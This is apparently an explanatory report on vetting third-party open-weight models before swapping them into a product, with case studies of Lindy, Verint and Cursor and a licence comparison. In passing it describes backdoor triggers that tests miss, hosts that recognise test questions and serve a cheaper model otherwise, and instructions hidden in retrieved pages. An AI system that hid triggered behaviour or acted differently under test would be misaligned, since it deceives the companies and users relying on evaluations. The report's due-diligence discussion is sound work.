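# What an application company should check before switching to a third-party open-weight model

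## What changes when a company replaces the model behind its product

Many companies sell software built on a language model that someone else trained. These *application companies* write the instructions, the screens and the links to their customers' data, and use the model to read and write text. A *swap* is the replacement of the model behind a product already in use. Companies make swaps when a cheaper or better model comes out or when a supplier shuts off the old one. The code change is often tiny, sometimes just the line containing the model's name.

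A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. To produce an answer, software turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through many calculations with the weights, and gets a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets others download the weights, while the developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, do not.

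Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Their share of traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, though one gateway is not the whole market. Cost is a large part of their appeal, and the loss in quality is now small. June figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

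### What comes with the download

A release usually consists of the weights, a model card and a licence. The model card is the developer's description of the model, and the licence sets out what others may do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% had an explicit licence, and only 21.2% had a use policy, which lists the purposes the developer forbids.

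Even if every candidate has a model card, a company comparing them can't count on finding the same facts in each. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) looked at 100 model cards and the documentation of five leading models and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels.

The biggest gap is information about the training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Developers gave no information on measures against unsuitable training data for 51.3% of the models, and they fully documented how they had curated the data for only seven. Fuller disclosure is possible but unusual. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of models released under a standard open-source licence, has public training code and training datasets, with none withheld. A permissive licence on the weights does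 not make up for missing data records because, as Chae and colleagues point out, people who hold rights in the training data may still bring claims.

A company also gets little or no explanation of why the model behaves as it does. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*, and rarely disclose this in any standard way. If the model refuses certain requests, the company cannot tell whether that behavior came from the developer or from another model whose outputs were used in training.

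Downloading a model's weights does not create a support contract, so the company may have no one to ask for help. *Unlocking the Weights*, an alert for companies from the law firm Cooley, warns that a company running the weights itself may also lack an indemnity, a supplier's promise to cover a customer's losses if, for example, an output infringes someone's copyright.

### Who holds the data and who can change the model

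The quickest way to adopt an open-weight model is through the developer's own service. The application company sends each prompt to the developer's servers and pays by the amount of text. The developer receives the data and decides when to update or withdraw the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) traced what happened to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. It notes that customers cannot keep a retired model, because every request fails on the shutdown date. Those models were closed. If a developer withdraws an open-weight model, the customer can run the same weights somewhere else.

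An open-weight model often runs on a *host*, a company that runs the weights on its own machines and sells access to them. The host sees the prompts, but the model's developer may not. Cooley notes that a host may offer contractual protection and established security controls. But the host is also another supplier to vet, and it can change what the customer gets without changing the model's name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a host may quantize the model (store each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run), train it further, add safety layers, rewrite prompts, or route requests to a related variant. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that hosts also choose the default system prompt and the settings that control how random the answers are, usually without documenting them.

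Most of the differences between hosts of the same model are honest engineering, but some may not be. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a range of cases, from harmless technical differences to a host that recognises likely test questions, answers those with the real model and sends other traffic to a cheaper one. A test result therefore applies only to a model as served by one host with one set of settings, and a company that changes host should run its tests again.

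A company has the most control when it runs the weights on machines it owns or rents. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits as more privacy for sensitive data, freedom to adapt the model and, on the company's own hardware, a version that stays the same for as long as the company wants. If the company rents cloud machines, the cloud provider is still a supplier to check. At early-2025 prices, the hardware for one large model, DeepSeek-V3, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. The company also takes on the work of securing the system, monitoring its use and blocking harmful output, some of which a host might have done.

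Finally, a company can train the model further and sell the result under its own name. The released model it starts from is its *base model*, though researchers also use that term more narrowly for a model that has had no training in how to behave. *Post-training* is the further training that shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. The company controls the new version, but it starts with whatever the base model already contains, and its customers are one step further removed from the original developer. *MÖVE* notes that a fine-tuned model may keep the base model's functions but lose its documentation. This choice is also harder to reverse. In Kim's data, projects that moved to a new model added a median of 6 lines of code if they had only sent prompts to the old one, but nearly 700 if they had fine-tuned it, because a new base model makes the old tuning useless.

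### One request, followed through a product

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering product at Verint, a software company. Clients use the product mainly in call centres, and it handles about 5.3 million chats a month. When a call-centre worker types a question during a call, the product searches a store of documents, ranks the passages it finds, and puts them into a prompt with standing instructions (a *system prompt*) to answer only from these sources and follow a set format. The model returns an answer with citations in XML, a format whose labelled fields other software can read. If the model cannot answer the question, it sets a flag in one of these fields, and the product shows a plain "I don't know".

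Other products add *tools*, which let the model's output trigger an action such as a database query or an email, or *filters*, separate programs that block certain inputs and outputs. Tursio, which sells search over business databases, turns each question into database operations. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that one query takes 33 model calls on average. A small change in the model's behaviour can therefore cause errors at many points.

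When a company replaces the model, the documents, tool permissions, filters and prompt wording can all stay the same. But the model determines whether the output follows the required format, how readily the product admits it doesn't know something, what it refuses, what it asserts when the documents don't answer the question, and how it reacts to an instruction that someone has hidden in a retrieved page.

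Verint tested replacements for Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, using largely the same prompt. The team ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce the required XML. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a similar problem until the engineers added examples to its prompt. On a small set of in-house questions, Claude 3 Haiku answered "I don't know" 11.7% of the time and Qwen3-32B 3.2%. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode raised the share of answers with unwanted stock phrases from 2.1% to 7.5%. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, as its main replacement, and the team estimated that it gave correct answers more often than Claude 3 Haiku.

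That was careful work, and more than most teams seem to do. An internal vetting covered training bias, privacy, compliance and licensing, and later tests covered format, correctness, "I don't know" answers, speed and style. But none of those later tests checked whether the model avoids one political subject or changes its behaviour after one particular word.

A new model with a better benchmark score can still get questions wrong that the old model got right. Suppose the old model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 720. The new model may have fixed 60 answers and broken 40. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the broken ones negative flips and measures them as a share of what the old model got right, here 40 out of 700, or 5.7%. It reports that no universal signal predicts which answers will flip, so a company has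 to compare the two models' answers to find them.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models by giving each one 900 prompts 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the prompts the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. At the next upgrade, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when the marking allowed small formatting errors. A human reader might never notice these errors, but a program that requires an exact format can fail because of them. These were closed models from a single developer, and I see no reason to expect less disruption from switching developers.

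Tursio saw the same thing in its tests. Prompts that passed every test on GPT-4-32k passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when a user asked for something "over time", and GPT-4.5-preview wrote remarks where the software expected data. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Many teams may not notice such failures. Among the code changes that Kim matched to a retired model, only 4.5% came with a message that mentioned an evaluation or a regression test. The sample includes many small public projects, and commercial teams may do better.

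### Why nobody can simply read the weights

With ordinary software, a buyer's engineers can open the source code and look for the line that blocks a word or sends data abroad. Flavio Copes' *Understand open weights* compares weights to a compiled program, which runs but does not show everything that went into making it. Weights are arguably even harder to inspect. A skilled engineer can work back from a compiled program to steps that a person can follow, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusted together, with no readable rule such as "refuse questions about this subject". Such a behaviour is spread across many numbers, each of which also affects other behaviour. Researchers can locate some behaviours inside a model, but no method produces a full list of what it will do.

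Most checking involves giving the model inputs and examining its outputs. This works well for faults that show up often, but thousands of tests can miss a fault that depends on a rare phrase if none of them contains the phrase.

### What a company owes, and to whom

*Due diligence* means investigating something before relying on it and monitoring it afterwards. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends that a company build due diligence into its policies, identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, tell people what it has done, and help to put right any harm that occurs. The guidance also covers firms that modify an existing model and redeploy it. The effort expected of a firm depends on its size, its part in the harm and the severity of that harm. The guidance is voluntary and separate from legal liability.

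Contracts and the law impose firmer duties. An application company may have promised its customers that their data will stay in one country or that only named suppliers will handle it, and switching models can unintentionally break such a promise. Legislation adds other duties, including European rules on who is responsible for a model built into a product.

A company can also owe a duty of care to people it has no contract with. The classic case is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916), decided by New York's highest court. A wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and threw him out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable maker, which had supplied it with 80,000 wheels and no known case of bad wood. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, but the court still held Buick liable. It ruled that the maker of a finished product had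 to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests", and that it owed this care to the people it could expect to use the product. Cardozo wrote, "The more probable the danger, the greater the need of caution."

The case concerned physical injury and a defect that a reasonable inspection could have found. It does not decide anything about software, and some defects in a model would escape such an inspection. But the reasoning applies fairly well to a company that puts its own name on a product with someone else's model inside. The model developer's good reputation does not excuse the company from checking the model itself. An app that suggests recipes needs less checking than one that advises patients on medicines.

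The new model may refuse, evade or slant its answers on political subjects, and the product then inherits that censorship. A particular word or situation, called a *trigger*, may make the model behave differently. If someone deliberately trained a harmful response to that trigger, it is a *backdoor*. The model may also refuse requests that customers need it to carry out, or carry out requests that the old model refused. Tests can provide evidence about all of these problems. The company needs documents to establish whether the licence permits its product and whether it can rely on the origin of the training data. If the developer has published none, the company can only ask.

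## Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and how fast companies switch

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that writes emails, manages calendars, prepares for meetings and follows up afterwards. In June 2026 its founder, Flo Crivello, announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lindy has published a fairly full account of how it switched. Crivello has since argued that the United States should ban Chinese models like the one Lindy uses, and his reasons are directly relevant to what Lindy did and didn't check.

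### A model bill larger than the payroll

An assistant like this is expensive to run because it does many small jobs every day and uses the model for each one. Lindy at first relied heavily on Anthropic's top models. Crivello recalls in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Anthropic was by far the company's largest expense, larger than payroll. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Lindy engineer Škvorc (2026) writes that the company had set its prices betting that models would get cheaper fast enough to make the product profitable.

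DeepSeek released two versions of V4 in preview on 24 April 2026, and Lindy chose the smaller one, V4 Flash. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. A forum post, *DeepSeek V4 is live in preview*, lists Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

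A company saves less than the difference in list prices suggests. In *Lindy Teammate*, a July interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Crivello described V4 Flash as 100 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model of roughly similar quality. Škvorc reports that costs fell by about 90%, a factor of ten, on the traffic that Lindy moved.

Part of the difference probably comes from *caching*. Much of each prompt repeats the previous one, and a host can store its work on the repeated text and charge less for it. Crivello says cached text is billed at a tenth of the full price, and according to The Cognitive Revolution, 85% of Lindy's text gets this discount. Lindy therefore pays 23.5% of the full input price. If the share dropped to 65%, it would pay 41.5%, raising its input bill by about three quarters at the same list prices. Crivello finds that hosts of open-weight models are worse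 at caching than the closed developers, and that DeepSeek often needs more turns to finish a task.

The saving also depends on accepting a weaker model. Crivello says Kimi K3, a much stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is not much cheaper than Claude. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price, a discount of 40%, far less than 90%.

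### What moved, and where it runs

According to Škvorc, Lindy moved most of the traffic for which it picks the model itself, and DeepSeek eventually handled all the traffic that Lindy had meant to move. News reports said that Lindy had moved 100% of its traffic, but Claude Sonnet still runs when a customer selects it or a harder task needs it. Lindy therefore still has a working way to switch back.

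Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that quite a few customers insist on Sonnet or Opus even when Lindy tells them the benchmark results are the same. By July he was also reconsidering V4 Flash as the default, because Lindy's new assistant, which works inside a team's Slack, needed a stronger model.

Lindy runs DeepSeek V4 on a host, Atlas Cloud, which The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions* describes as a US company hosting the model on US soil. DeepSeek therefore doesn't see Lindy's prompts or the customer emails in them. But hosting the model in the US doesn't change its weights, so anything DeepSeek trained into them is still there.

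### What Lindy tested

Lindy began with offline evals, tests that replay real tasks and score the results without involving users. It tested GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and V4 Flash. It also compared hosts and found that the same model's scores varied between them. Škvorc suspects that quantized weights or faulty software caused the differences.

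V4 Flash did best on Lindy's kind of work. An automatic optimizer then rewrote the prompts until the offline scores roughly matched the old setup's. Crivello said in July that Lindy had hundreds of evals, possibly more than a thousand, and spent about $10,000 on this step for each major new model.

Next, Lindy gave the new model to a small percentage of users, including its own staff. It watched online evals, which score the model on live use, and retention, meaning whether customers keep using the product. As long as neither declined, it sent more traffic to DeepSeek.

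An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, did well offline, but when Lindy tried it on a small slice of real use, one user said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Live results also deserve more weight in general, because an optimizer that rewrites prompts to raise a test score will partly fit them to those particular tests. A matching score afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on tasks the optimizer never saw.

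Lindy switched quickly. One copy of Škvorc's post is dated 9 June, 46 days after DeepSeek released the V4 preview. Škvorc recommends gathering at least a few weeks of retention data. If Lindy spent three weeks collecting it, 25 days were left to run offline tests, compare hosts and tune prompts. Lindy may have developed its tests and routine while working on other candidates, but it can't have tested V4 before the preview.

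Škvorc mentions no tests for political censorship, hidden triggers or changes in what the assistant refuses, though Lindy may have run some without writing about them. Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asks his product what happened at Tiananmen, it answers that it can't talk about that. He also thinks a model like this could contain a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, and that researchers can't yet rule this out. As a business owner, he doubts that his users ask about Tiananmen very often, but he says he is "immensely concerned" as a citizen.

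He is probably right about his users, but their questions are a poor guide to what the model reads, because an email assistant processes whatever strangers send. Retention can also miss problems. It falls when the assistant often annoys many people, but not when a summary leaves out a political point and the reader has no way of knowing, or when the phrase that would trigger a backdoor hasn't yet appeared in anyone's inbox.

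### From release to use

Six or seven weeks is not unusual. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its flagship model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 when K2.5 was about eight weeks old, and launched it to more than a million daily users without at first saying which model it was built on. Within six weeks of Kimi K3's release in July, Harvey, a legal technology company, announced a model it had trained on top of K3, as Nolan (2026) reported in late August in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. That time included Harvey's own post-training, which left less time to examine K3. Harvey's customers may have received the model after the announcement.

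Other companies have moved only part of their work. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and used the models for routine jobs such as code review and document summaries. Those engineers are the first to see a bad answer. Coinbase's AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing, according to *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Thomson Reuters moved one task, document review, from Claude to an in-house model developed from Alibaba's Qwen. Nolan reports this move and Harvey's announcement as signs of a shift among established firms.

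Individuals made the fastest switches. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, adopted Kimi K3 for many of his daily activities within days of its launch (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*). He can stop using it as soon as it disappoints him. His experience is some evidence of how convenient K3 is, but it doesn't show whether Mozilla would put it in a product.

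Sometimes the provider chooses the date of a switch. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash around 10 September and announced that from 14 September it would answer every request for V4 Pro with the new, smaller model. Customers of DeepSeek's own service had about four days to test the replacement. Code that used the old model name would keep working, so a company that missed the announcement might not notice the change.

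These examples overstate the typical speed, because a company that spends a year testing a model, or tests one and rejects it, rarely makes the news. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, reported by BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Some founders still see no reason to switch. Jon Gordner, whose startup Comment.io is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing its mistakes.

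### How many companies have switched

The most dramatic figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. 凤凰网 reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 2 to 8 November 2026. Chinese models produced 55% of them and had led American ones for 28 weeks in a row. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then about eight weeks old, accounted for a quarter of the total. But tokens measure volume rather than the number of companies using a model. AI agents use 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so a few developers with busy agents can outweigh many companies in these figures.

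Figures for businesses are lower. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the annual report of a firm that has invested in Anthropic, draws on a September survey of almost 400 US decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that open models' share of US business tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The two trends are compatible because open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. At those prices, 19 million open-model tokens cost $2.47 and 81 million closed-model tokens cost $56.70, so open models account for about 4% of the bill.

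Another index, from the software company Databricks, showed faster growth. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of business tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Each of these sources covers a different set of users, so the upward trend is more reliable than any one number.

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, counts firms instead of tokens. It tracks how many of its customers pay a *model-serving platform*, a service that sells access to many models, including open-weight ones. Among firms that bought any AI, the share paying such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), 6.1% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*), and 6.4% in August, or 3.6% of all businesses (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

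Because these platforms also sell closed models, Ramp thinks the true share of open-model users is probably lower. But the measure can miss firms that run the weights on their own machines. Few of the firms it counts have switched completely, since 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic in June. Their median AI bill that month was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI buyer. A small group of such firms could produce a large share of the tokens, which helps explain how the token counts and Ramp's figures can both be right.

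These numbers don't measure how much testing anyone did. A token counts the same whether the company evaluated the model for six months or switched in a morning, and some of the tokens and payments come from the evaluations themselves. A company may not even know that it has an open-weight model to test. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight.

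### What it costs to wait

Crivello told CNBC that the swap was "a matter of survival for the business", as Quartz (2026) reports. If a company's model bill exceeds its payroll, each week of delay is expensive, and a rival that switches first can charge less. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he can't refuse these models while they are available, because his competitors will use them.

This is a good argument against waiting a year, but a much weaker one against waiting two weeks. 凤凰网 puts Lindy's saving at millions of dollars a year. If it is $3 million, two more weeks of testing would cost about $115,000 in lost savings. If Lindy saves that much in a single quarter, as Crivello's remarks to CNBC might suggest, the two weeks would cost about $460,000. That is a lot of money for 25 people, but it is a one-off cost, and much of the extra testing could run alongside the prompt tuning without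 delaying the switch.

Closed models are getting cheaper too. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80% three weeks after launch, Axios reports. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 21% in a month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Crivello has said he would go back to Anthropic if it cut its prices. So Lindy might have got some of the saving without changing developers, though probably not all of it.

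The larger problem is that savings don't show whether the model is safe. Lower costs, matching test scores and steady retention are good evidence that customers will accept the new model, but they would look the same if it had a backdoor that nobody had yet triggered. And if the assistant leaks a customer's email, much of the harm falls on the customer and the people who wrote to them, so a founder who considers only the harm to the company will test too little.

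Crivello more or less agrees. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, suggested audits and mandatory insurance instead of a ban, with higher premiums for products that run on DeepSeek than for those that run on Claude. Crivello liked the idea but asked who would do the work. Everyone who uses a model benefits when somebody examines and retrains it, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. He would like an AI agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could certify models as fit for use.

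That point is fair for certifying a model for the whole country, but it doesn't apply to simple checks on a company's own product. Asking Lindy's assistant 300 political questions, each with 10,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token answer, would cost about 50 cents at V4 Flash's list price, and someone would need time to read the answers.

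## Cursor's Composer 2: licence terms and telling customers which model is inside

Lindy announced which model it had moved to, but three months earlier Cursor had added Composer 2 to its code editor without saying that it had trained the model from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A programmer found out within hours, and a senior Moonshot employee publicly accused Cursor of ignoring the licence. A day later Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor on the launch. Whether Cursor had permission all along depended on a contract that outsiders couldn't see. The same is true of many companies that use an open-weight model through a host.

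### From launch to admission in little more than a day

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, the date reported that morning in Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credits the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, so an attentive reader could tell that Composer 2 had a base model, but the post doesn't name it.

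A developer who posts as Fynn set up a proxy, a program that records the traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers. According to VentureBeat, the traffic contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "k2p5" is K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good attempts at tasks. "0317" appears to be March 17, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again, but the identifier was already public.

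Later that day Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, posted that a test had shown Composer 2's tokenizer to be identical to Kimi's, as KOCPC (2026) reports. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and it is hard to replace after training because the model has learned from text split that way. A match is therefore good evidence of a common origin, though not proof, since anyone can reuse a published tokenizer. Du asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company had neither respected the licence nor paid. The posts later disappeared, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*.

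Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, at first confirmed only that Composer 2 had started from "an open-source base", and named Kimi K2.5 when people pressed. Robinson added that about a quarter of the computing work behind the model had gone into the base, and that Cursor believed it was following the licence through its agreements with the host, Fireworks AI. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base "a miss" and promised to name the next model's base from the start. On 20 March Moonshot's official account wrote that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026) copied the post the same day.

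Reports disagree about who discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and when. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. But in KOCPC's account, Du cited both the model identifier and the tokenizer as evidence, so Fynn's discovery must have come first. Time zones also make the dates easy to confuse. Bloomberg's story appeared at 3 p.m. UTC, which is 11 p.m. in Beijing, so a post that American readers saw on the 19th could be dated the 20th in China. Some coverage came later, such as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* on 23 March.

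It is harder to explain why Du and Moonshot's official account took opposite views. Du, as head of pretraining, may not have known what Moonshot had signed with Fireworks, or the two companies may have settled the matter after the complaint. Moonshot did not date the partnership in its statement, so the statement fits both explanations.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about coding and how well they tracked state, the values that change as a program runs. It also considered how efficiently each model would run. These criteria make sense for a coding model, but none of them would reveal a backdoor, a political slant or a licence problem.

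### What the public licence required

Moonshot released K2.5 under what it calls a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Moonshot added one condition, which Willison's *13 posts tagged "kimi"* (2026) quotes in an entry from January. If "the Software (or any derivative works thereof)" is used for a commercial product or service with over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue, "you shall prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the licence file for the earlier Kimi K2, contains the same condition with the older model's name.

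Cursor's reported revenue in February 2026 was running at about $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. Its user count, a little over a million a day, was far below the limit on users, but passing either limit is enough. Cursor could have argued that Composer 2 was a separate product with its own, smaller revenue, but Composer 2 would still have passed the threshold once it brought in 12% of the company's income. The condition also extends to derivative works, so Cursor's own training almost certainly didn't exempt Composer 2.

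So if only the public licence applied, Cursor should have shown "Kimi K2.5" in the editor itself. Sanger's remedy of naming the base model in the launch post would not have been enough.

The condition is less clear in other cases. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether a company that uses Kimi only to clean a dataset, then trains its own model on that data, has "used" Kimi for the resulting product. Duan also asked what counts as a derivative work of a model, and how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. An application company that uses one model to prepare training data for another could face the first of these questions, and would do better to ask the first model's developer than to guess.

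Most application companies are far below the thresholds. A single product would need more than $240 million in annual revenue to trigger the display rule. But a company that chooses a model while it is small may still be using it, or a model trained from it, when its revenue reaches that level. The company should record the threshold and the name of the person who will check it each year.

### When a host's agreement replaces the public licence

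A model's owner can offer it to everyone under a public licence and also make private deals on other terms. Moonshot could let a host offer K2.5 without the display rule and pass that permission on to its customers. Robinson's defence and Moonshot's statement both suggest an arrangement like this. Moonshot said that Cursor trained and ran the model on Fireworks' platform, which suggests that the partnership covered derivative models too, but it didn't mention the display rule.

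Moonshot has a contract with Fireworks, and Fireworks has one with Cursor. An application company in Cursor's position should ask about the first contract, because Fireworks can't give Cursor rights that it never received. The host will probably refuse to share the whole contract, which is likely to include prices. An extract would be enough, or a letter from the developer that names the model and version, confirms that the permission covers models trained from it, and lists the public terms that no longer apply. The application company should also find out what happens to its own trained version if the host and the developer have a dispute.

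Cursor's customers can ask to see the part of Cursor's contract with Fireworks that covers rights in the model. They would probably be better protected by a promise in their own contract that Cursor holds the necessary rights and will cover their losses if it doesn't, because they could enforce that promise themselves. They are unlikely to recover anything from Moonshot, whose licence supplies the model "as is", with no guarantee against infringement.

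The public licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, released in July 2026, waives both the display rule and a new rule for sellers of model access when a company reaches K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A company on a certified host therefore has less to check than Cursor did, since it only needs to confirm that the host is certified. If it later moves to a cheaper host that Moonshot hasn't certified, or runs the weights on its own machines, those rules may apply.

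A host can also add restrictions. DeepSeek releases the weights and code of its V4 models under the plain MIT licence. NVIDIA, which offers V4 Pro as a trial service, applies its own trial terms to the service and its own model agreement to the model, and lists MIT only as additional information. A developer building a prototype on NVIDIA's service would therefore need to read NVIDIA's terms, not just DeepSeek's licence.

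### How the main families compare

Model developers change their licence terms between releases, and sometimes use different terms for two models released together. The table below lists the public terms for anyone who downloads the weights. All of these licences also require copies of the model to include some kind of notice.

| Model | Public licence | Duty to display the name | Limits on large companies | Permitted use and territory |
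|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None | None | No restrictions |
| Qwen (July 2025 releases) | Apache 2.0 | None | None | No restrictions |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None | None | No restrictions |
| GLM-5.3 | Own text, close to MIT | None | Sellers of model access with group revenue over $10 billion a year need a security review | No further restrictions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | "Kimi K2.5", above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | None | No restrictions |
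| Kimi K3 | Own text | "Kimi K3", at the same thresholds | Sellers of model access with group revenue over $20 million a year need an agreement with Moonshot | Use must be lawful |
| Llama 4 | Own text | "Built with Llama", at any size | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Use policy applies; no rights for companies based in the EU |

The Qwen entry is based on Willison's note that Alibaba released all its July 2025 models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that includes rights under the contributors' patents. A company considering a newer Qwen model should read that model's own licence. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has also tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, in which case there are no weights to license.

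Kimi K3's licence has two $20 million revenue limits that are easy to confuse. The display rule's limit applies to one product's revenue in a month. The limit for sellers of model access applies to the whole corporate group's revenue over 12 months, which averages about $1.7 million a month. According to Interconnected, nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the second limit.

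Moonshot calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving outsiders access to a model in a way that leaves them meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes products that use the model only within particular features, and services that only pass requests to someone else's host. An email assistant such as Lindy's would probably fall outside it. But application companies often launch a finished product and later let customers build on it through a programming interface. If customers can send their own prompts more or less directly to the model, the company may have started selling model access without realising it. Since the whole group's revenue counts, a small company could also exceed the limit as soon as a large one buys it.

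K3's exemption for internal use applies only if neither the model nor its outputs reach third parties. A team that uses K3 to summarise its own meetings is clearly exempt. If programmers use it to write code that ships to customers, its outputs have arguably reached third parties, and the company can't rely on the exemption.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 defines a model service in almost the same way but sets the limit 500 times higher. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai alone decides the scope and method of the security review, and concludes that the licence works like MIT for a company of ordinary size. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under MIT, so a company that would rather not track the clause can use that model if it is good enough.

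Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the most demanding in the table for a small company. Anyone who distributes a model trained from Llama 4, or on its outputs, must start the model's name with "Llama". If Cursor had used Llama 4, Composer 2 would have needed a different name. Meta also does not license Llama 4 to companies whose main place of business is in the European Union, although people there may use products that contain it.

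Private agreements carry a risk that plain MIT terms don't. Under the older Kimi licences, a US host could download the weights and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Most hosts now need a contract with Moonshot to offer K3. Interconnected argues that this makes it easier for the US government to intervene, since rules on transactions with foreign companies apply more clearly to a contract than to a download. If that happened, an application company could lose its host through no fault of its own. It could still run the weights itself if it had the hardware for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

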